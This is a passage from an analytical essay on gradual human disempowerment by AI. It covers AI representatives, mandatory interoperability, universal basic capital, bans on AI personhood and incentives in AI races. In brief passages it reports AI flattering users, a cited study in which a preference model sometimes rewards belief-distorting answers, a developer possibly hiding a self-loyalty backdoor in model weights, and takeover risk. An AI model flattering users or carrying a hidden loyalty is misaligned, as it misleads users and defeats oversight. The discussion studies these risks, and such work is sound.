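Kulveit replied that the people who nominally run large institutions often serve those institutions more than they direct them. Britain has collected customs in the monarch's name since about the 13th century. Early kings had a lot of influence over these taxes and could spend the money, but today's king can do neither. Another commenter objected that British kings didn't lose their power gradually and unnoticed, since Parliament's side beheaded Charles I and later overthrew James II. This makes the example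 weaker evidence that power can slip away peacefully, but it still shows that someone can keep a title and a palace after losing control of the revenue.

Kulveit also asked whom a government's AI would obey. If it obeys the state as an institution, officials may end up approving decisions they don't really control. If it obeys the president personally, the republic becomes something close to a dictatorship. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't foresee losing control to the state's AI and change its goals. They might, but someone needs the authority to do so, and a constitution that divides power to prevent dictatorship also makes it harder for anyone to have that authority.

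Davidson suggests that the state tax AI and give everyone some of the money, on condition that they invest it and spend only the returns. People without capital would then have an income that doesn't depend on a new handout every year. Kulveit objects that people also depend on the state to enforce their property rights. Davidson replies that they already do. But as another commenter points out, a worker who loses their savings can still earn a wage, while a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. Having only capital therefore makes people more vulnerable to the state, even if the law stays the same.

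Representatives, like a gift of capital, would have to come while voters still had some power. Greenblatt says it is unclear whether good advisers could arrive before much of the disempowerment has happened. The commenter who argued that they would come too late also doubted that anyone would provide them. Somebody would have to train a loyal model for every person, including people with no economic value, and pay for the computing power. A government could also make the reasonable-sounding demand that the models obey its laws before their users, and then rewrite the laws.

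### Whether people want good advice

Even an early, loyal representative is useful only to someone who listens to it. Steven Byrnes, another participant in the *Gradual Disempowerment* discussion, suggested a "law of conservation of wisdom", meaning that if people lack wisdom, an AI that serves their preferences won't create any. Many people would rather not question their religion or their politics, and an AI that respects this is aligned to its user even if the user ends up miserable. The AI could push the user to think harder, but then its developers would be deciding which of the user's wishes matter most. Byrnes also gave the optimistic view, that people who dislike where things are heading will ask their AI what to do about it. He didn't choose between the two views.

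One reply draws on Christiano's argument about a world in which an unaligned AI has 1% of the resources and spends all of them on long-term influence, while people spend only a tenth of theirs that way. The AI ends up with about 10% of the influence, which is a one-time loss for people. By the same reasoning, if only 1% of people listen to good advice, human control might fall to a hundredth of its earlier level, but those people could then keep their share.

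This works for investing but not for problems that need nearly everyone to cooperate. If half the decision-makers let their AI systems negotiate a treaty against cutting back human oversight, and the other half refuse to take part, the race continues. It doesn't work for elections either because, as Davidson points out, a well-informed minority can copy successful investors but can't outvote the majority.

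Kulveit's objection about culture goes further, because it concerns what people want. Culture largely shapes consumers' preferences, which economists usually take as given, so whoever produces most of the culture can influence what people will pay for. Kulveit gives the example of anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan that influence right-wing American discussion on Twitter and, through it, Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times richer than the people running the accounts.

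Davidson replied that human buyers would still shape culture by deciding what to pay for. People whom AI exploits will visibly do badly and lose status, and others will copy those who flourish. Davidson thinks the ideas that harmed Musk have generally also reduced his influence. People would also own the AI systems that produce the culture. But people already own the companies that produce clickbait, and they often profit from content they wouldn't want their own children to see.

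Another commenter was more hopeful about competition between ideas. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, although he was hostile to it, because few writers who flattered the aristocracy were as witty. AI could make witty writing cheap to produce. Even if people who wanted to keep humans in control paid for only 1% of AI-written content, their content might be about as engaging as the rest, and readers could choose what they liked. This helps only if readers come across that content, which depends on who runs the recommendation systems.

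In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) argues that cultural disempowerment conceals itself. Someone who can't find work knows that something is wrong, but someone whose values have changed may feel content. This is a problem for representatives, which are supposed to serve the values their users have now. The claim is also hard to test, because people who are content with AI-made culture would look the same whether it had captured them or they simply liked it.

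*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence about how AI affects users' judgment. The study used Claude models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. It looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which users left moral judgments or important personal decisions to Claude. The potential to distort beliefs was severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, making it the most common severe problem. Potential for at least one of the three problems was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about society and culture, and under 1% of those about software.

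Conversations with signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048% of the sample, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018% they had taken actions that didn't fit their values, such as sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a likely lower bound, since many users who regret following advice never come back to say so. The study covers one company's chatbot and looks at each conversation separately, so it can't show how a person's values change over years, and its low rates are weak evidence against slow cultural drift.

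The users' ratings are more worrying for Greenblatt's proposal. In a separate set of rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems got a higher proportion of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users had actually adopted false beliefs, though ratings were well below average where users had acted against their values and often regretted it. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores possible answers during training. It sometimes gave a higher score to the more disempowering answer, even though Anthropic had trained it to reward helpful, honest and harmless ones.

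Davidson considers a scenario in which companies stop selling truthful AI because customers prefer flattery, and finds it coherent but not very likely. AI has to be truthful where people can check its answers, and this might carry over to other subjects. A warning about a company's finances is fairly easy to check after a few years. A warning that a user's favourite politician is weakening democracy is much harder to check, and the user may give the representative a thumbs-down for it.

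## Measures proposed to accompany user alignment

### Who controls the representative

Competition protects users from a flattering AI only if they can switch to an honest one that is just as capable. Today, the few companies that train the most capable models also decide how those models behave. In *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, Greenblatt proposes mandatory interoperability, a law or industry norm that would make these companies let outsiders customise their models and try to align them differently.

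Prompting is too shallow for this, so Greenblatt wants outsiders to be able to retrain all of a model's weights, score every word or word fragment it produces during training, and attach probes, which are small add-ons that read its internal activity. Independent inspectors could check that the company wasn't tampering with this access. A more robust option would be for the company to give its weights to several secure third parties to run. Rival firms could then sell their own versions of the same model and compete on how well each one serves its user. Greenblatt compares this to Chromium, the shared code behind several competing web browsers. The nearest existing AI project that Greenblatt mentions is NDIF, in which David Bau and others offer deep access to models, though at first more for studying than customising them.

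The same access would let someone train a model to help make a bioweapon. Greenblatt would therefore add narrow restrictions against misuse that could kill large numbers of people. AI companies would comply with a misuse standard and otherwise sell access as a commodity, without terms of service that give them much control over what customers build. At a minimum, they would have to be open about their terms and how they ban users.

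Publishing the weights would free users from the developer altogether. But Greenblatt doubts that open models can keep up with the big companies' models, and thinks that forcing the companies to publish their best models would be difficult and very dangerous. Nobody can recall a published model. Under interoperability, the weights stay on secure servers, so the operator can still refuse a dangerous request.

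An operator who can refuse dangerous requests can refuse others too. The misuse layer makes it easier for governments to do what the critic feared, which was to make representatives obey the law and then rewrite the law. A legislature could extend the definition of misuse from pathogens to "extremism" without changing anyone's right to customise a model. The developer could also hide a loyalty to itself in the weights before handing them over, and a firm that fine-tunes the model might not find it.

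Another commenter argued that interoperability wouldn't reduce power concentration much, because AI companies get their power from their profits and from having better models than the public. Open weights would cut the profits, but access to fine-tuning would reduce neither the profits nor the companies' lead. Someone replied that rival firms might take some of the profits if the access were cheap enough. That is possible, but Greenblatt counts it as an advantage that AI companies could earn roughly as much as before under the plan, and the plan can't both preserve their profits and distribute them among rivals. It is better suited to protecting users' control over their own representatives, though firms that compete for users may end up competing to flatter them.

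A commenter on Kulveit's post proposed a more drastic design. The government would give every citizen an equally powerful AI with that citizen's values, and these AIs would debate under fixed rules in a parliament as large as the population. Stronger private AI would be illegal. This would address Kulveit's worry that companies will have better representatives, but it would also make the state the only supplier. A government that captured the system would therefore control everyone's representative.

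### Income and capital for everyone

A loyal AI representative can do little for someone with no savings and no job. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine ask governments to prepare in case there are large numbers of such people. One option is a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) that holds shares in highly automated companies and must pay a set percentage directly to citizens. Another is a constitutional duty on governments to meet basic needs. Either would keep consumer businesses running, and some people could use the money to start their own.

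Huang and Manning's main concern in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* is timing. They argue that by the time most people need redistribution, the owners of AI may be powerful enough to avoid taxes, and everyone else too weak to make them pay. They prefer "predistribution", which means spreading skills and income-producing assets before automation is complete. As an American precedent, they cite the GI Bill of 1944, which gave veterans access to education, housing and business loans. In one of their examples, a trucking company contributes shares in return for permission to run driverless lorries, and the drivers it replaces receive some of those shares.

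Huang and Manning think politicians may not introduce a large basic income until labour markets collapse. It isn't obvious why the same politicians would hand out capital any sooner. They answer that early measures can be modest, because small investments made before inequality sets in can shift more wealth over time than later redistribution.

The United States has started on a very small scale with Trump accounts, into which the government pays $1,000. Children born from 2025 to 2028 qualify. At an 8% return, the $1,000 grows to about $4,000 in 18 years, less than 1% of the $500,000 someone would need to live on $40,000 a year. In On Point's *Could 'predistribution' shrink America's wealth gap?*, the journalist Rana Foroohar called such measures admirable but said they wouldn't close the wealth gap.

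A much larger proposal comes from Senator Bernie Sanders, whose bill, introduced in June 2026, would take half the stock of the biggest American AI companies in a one-time tax, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The fund would be worth about $7 trillion at the valuations of the time, and an annual payout of 5% would give everyone in the country a little over $1,000. Paying each of about 340 million people $40,000 a year at the same rate would require a fund nearly 40 times as large. Sanders expects the fund to grow with the companies, and they could become far more valuable if AI takes over most work. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) warns that companies or their shareholders might challenge the law as unconstitutional.

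President Trump has discussed voluntary stakes instead, though the White House had released no details by July 2026. OpenAI reportedly raised the idea of giving the government 5% of the company (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. That is a large sum for the Treasury but only about $175 per American, and a 5% annual payout would give each person less than $9 a year.

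Public stakes also have a drawback, by Drago and Laine's own argument. A government that owns part of an AI company gains when the company grows, as Axios points out, and the company can grow by replacing more workers. American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* adds that a government shareholder has reason to protect established firms from competitors. The state would profit from companies it regulates and depend a little less on taxing people's work. Norway's established democracy has survived a similar arrangement, in which a 78% tax on oil goes into a public fund.

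Giving the assets to citizens directly would avoid some of this. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* calls this universal basic capital, and distinguishes it from a fund that the government owns. People would own the assets, and their representatives could invest them by copying the most successful investors, but people could also sell them. Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers in 1992, and many poor people sold theirs cheaply to buyers who grew rich on them. Epoch AI mentions limits on selling as a possible safeguard. Such limits prevent a family from losing everything in one bad year, but also stop it from using the capital in an emergency.

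### Keeping ownership human

Drago and Laine would also ban AI systems from owning assets or shares, sitting on boards, or serving as senior executives. They admit this sounds silly now, but want the principle in law before AI is good enough for companies to give it these roles.

The American states of Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have moved in this direction by banning legal personhood for AI, according to AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars government bodies from recognising an AI, a plant, a lake or the weather as a legal person. Tennessee's law of April 2026, which FastDemocracy tracks, excludes AI from the meaning of "person" in the state's statutes. AI systems could not normally own property before these laws either, so the laws mostly stop a court or a later government from changing that.

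Ohio's House Bill 469 comes closer to what Drago and Laine want. According to an analysis from the Ohio Legislature, the bill as introduced would bar an AI from owning property or serving as an officer, director or manager of a company, and any attempt to appoint one would have no legal effect. Property associated with an AI would belong to whoever is responsible for its development, deployment or operation. For an AI representative, those could be three different parties. Drago and Laine's mechanism needs the earnings to go to the user, but under this wording the developer could claim them.

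The bill also counts companies as persons, as the law generally does. So a company could own everything its AI systems produce while its one human director approves whatever they recommend. Kulveit and colleagues warned in *Gradual Disempowerment* that companies would have strong economic reasons to delegate authority to AI whatever the law intended. The ban prevents AI systems from building up wealth in their own name, which matters if people lose control altogether. It does much less to limit power concentration, because the few people who own the companies can easily comply.

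Others object that the bans come too early. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, which counted such bills in twelve states, argues that legal personhood for AI could have both costs and benefits, and that lawmakers should avoid a lasting decision for now.

### Institutions that no longer need citizens

Kulveit thinks that people also need something like a state "aligned with empowering its citizens". Drago and Laine say more about how to get one. Campaign finance reform and stricter anti-corruption laws would make it harder for companies to turn profits into favourable legislation. AI could help by collecting information on which firms have lobbied for a bill and what changes they seem to want. Courts and legislatures would have to work much faster, because a president or prime minister with AI could carry out a policy long before a judge ruled on it, and so become the only real authority.

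*Gradual Disempowerment* proposes a wider range of measures. Kulveit and colleagues would first measure the problem, for example by tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, or the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. They would then limit AI's influence through taxes and mandatory human oversight, and strengthen people's influence through better democratic processes, laws that humans can understand, and AI delegates.

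Kulveit and colleagues don't expect too much from these measures. They call limits on AI stopgaps. The more value a limit sacrifices, the more companies gain by getting around it, and countries that adopt strict limits may fall behind those that don't. They are unsure that more direct democracy would help, because it would expose the state more to any harmful change in culture. Their last category, aligning society's institutions as a whole, is mostly a research programme, and they say nobody has yet offered a compelling vision of the result. Greenblatt would leave that research to people's AI representatives. Laine isn't sure that AI which can automate ordinary machine-learning research would do genuine work on such questions, and would at least want the representatives to be very carefully aligned first.

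The political reforms are supposed to protect people who are losing their political leverage, but people need that leverage to get the reforms passed. A union can threaten a strike to win campaign finance reform only while its members' work is worth something. After that, the reform depends on the goodwill of politicians whose donors it would hurt.

For now, most people still have their leverage. The Congressional Research Service found no evidence of widespread disruption to the labour market from AI as of July 2026. But without such disruption, few voters feel any urgency, and they may have little time to act once they do. If the length of tasks AI agents can complete, as measured by METR, kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about a hundredfold in the two years between congressional elections.

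Some reforms are more exposed to this problem than others. Faster courts would also help companies that want to enforce contracts, so that reform has supporters who will still be powerful later. Campaign finance reform has fewer such supporters. The bans on AI personhood passed easily, with Tennessee's House voting 93 to 2 in favour, but hardly anyone loses anything from them today. Sanders's bill would take half the shares of AI companies from their owners, and it was still only a proposal when the Congressional Research Service described it in late August. If measures that take little from anyone continue to pass and those that take a lot don't, people will spend the years when they have leverage on reforms that barely needed it.

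It is probably best to start with reforms that leave people with more leverage than they used to win them. Shares held directly by citizens do this to some extent, because shareholders have votes and a reason to defend them. A constitutional right to basic needs does this less, because it depends on courts to enforce it. Greenblatt supports redistribution and preserving democracy but thinks there are better things to work on now. Laine argues that governments rarely adopt a new way of coordinating until someone has shown that it works at scale, so people who want one ready in time should already be testing it.

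### Races between institutions

Even a state that wants to empower its citizens may cut human oversight if a rival state gains an advantage by doing so. Agreements could prevent this, and AI could help states reach them. Drago and Laine expect AI to make contracts among many parties easier to negotiate, much as Krier hopes personal agents will help neighbours negotiate. AI could also enforce simple agreements, for instance by paying a contractor automatically once the work is satisfactory.

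Arms control is hard because each side wants to inspect the other without revealing its own secrets. Drago and Laine suggest an AI auditor that runs a program both sides have agreed on, examines confidential data and reports only the result. Both sides would need proof that nobody had altered the program or fed it false data. If that worked, a government could prove that it was respecting a limit on its AI systems without revealing how they work.

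Banning the development of some kinds of AI is the most direct way to stop a race. Anthony Aguirre has proposed such bans, and a commenter on Greenblatt's post was surprised that neither the intelligence curse nor *Gradual Disempowerment* gave them much attention. Drago and Laine are wary of bans because somebody has to run them, which concentrates control over AI. They criticise a plan from the campaign group PauseAI under which a global authority would decide when anyone could train a model with more than a billion parameters, a threshold below the size of GPT-2. PauseAI concedes that centralising AI might make a takeover more dangerous.

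Sanders's bill would create a milder version of such an authority. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the public's shares and could block decisions it thought harmful. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down. But the bill covers only American companies, so the commission would have to consider whether slowing them would just let foreign ones catch up.

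Asked about bans, Kulveit said that a ban has to be "incentive compatible", meaning that the parties have a reason to agree to it. He said enforcement isn't the main difficulty, since powerful actors can enforce things by force.

A made-up example shows why a fair-sounding ban can fail this test. Suppose two states are racing to build a decisive AI system. There is a 10% chance that the race ends in a disaster in which both get nothing. Otherwise, the leader wins everything 80% of the time and its rival 20%. If they race, the leader can expect 72% of the prize and its rival 18%. A ban that avoids the disaster and divides the benefits equally gives the leader only 50%, so the leader refuses. A split of 77% to 23% would leave both better off. Both can gain only because the ban saves the 10% they would lose on average to disaster, so if neither state believes in the danger, no split will seem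 better to both than racing.

The rival also has to trust the leader to hand over its 23% later, when the leader may be strong enough to keep it. Finding the right split and making it binding is a coordination problem, and Kulveit guesses that a good solution will probably involve AI helping people to coordinate. The race may produce AI that is good enough for this, but possibly too late to help. Kulveit therefore wants developers to advance AI's ability to coordinate faster than its other abilities.
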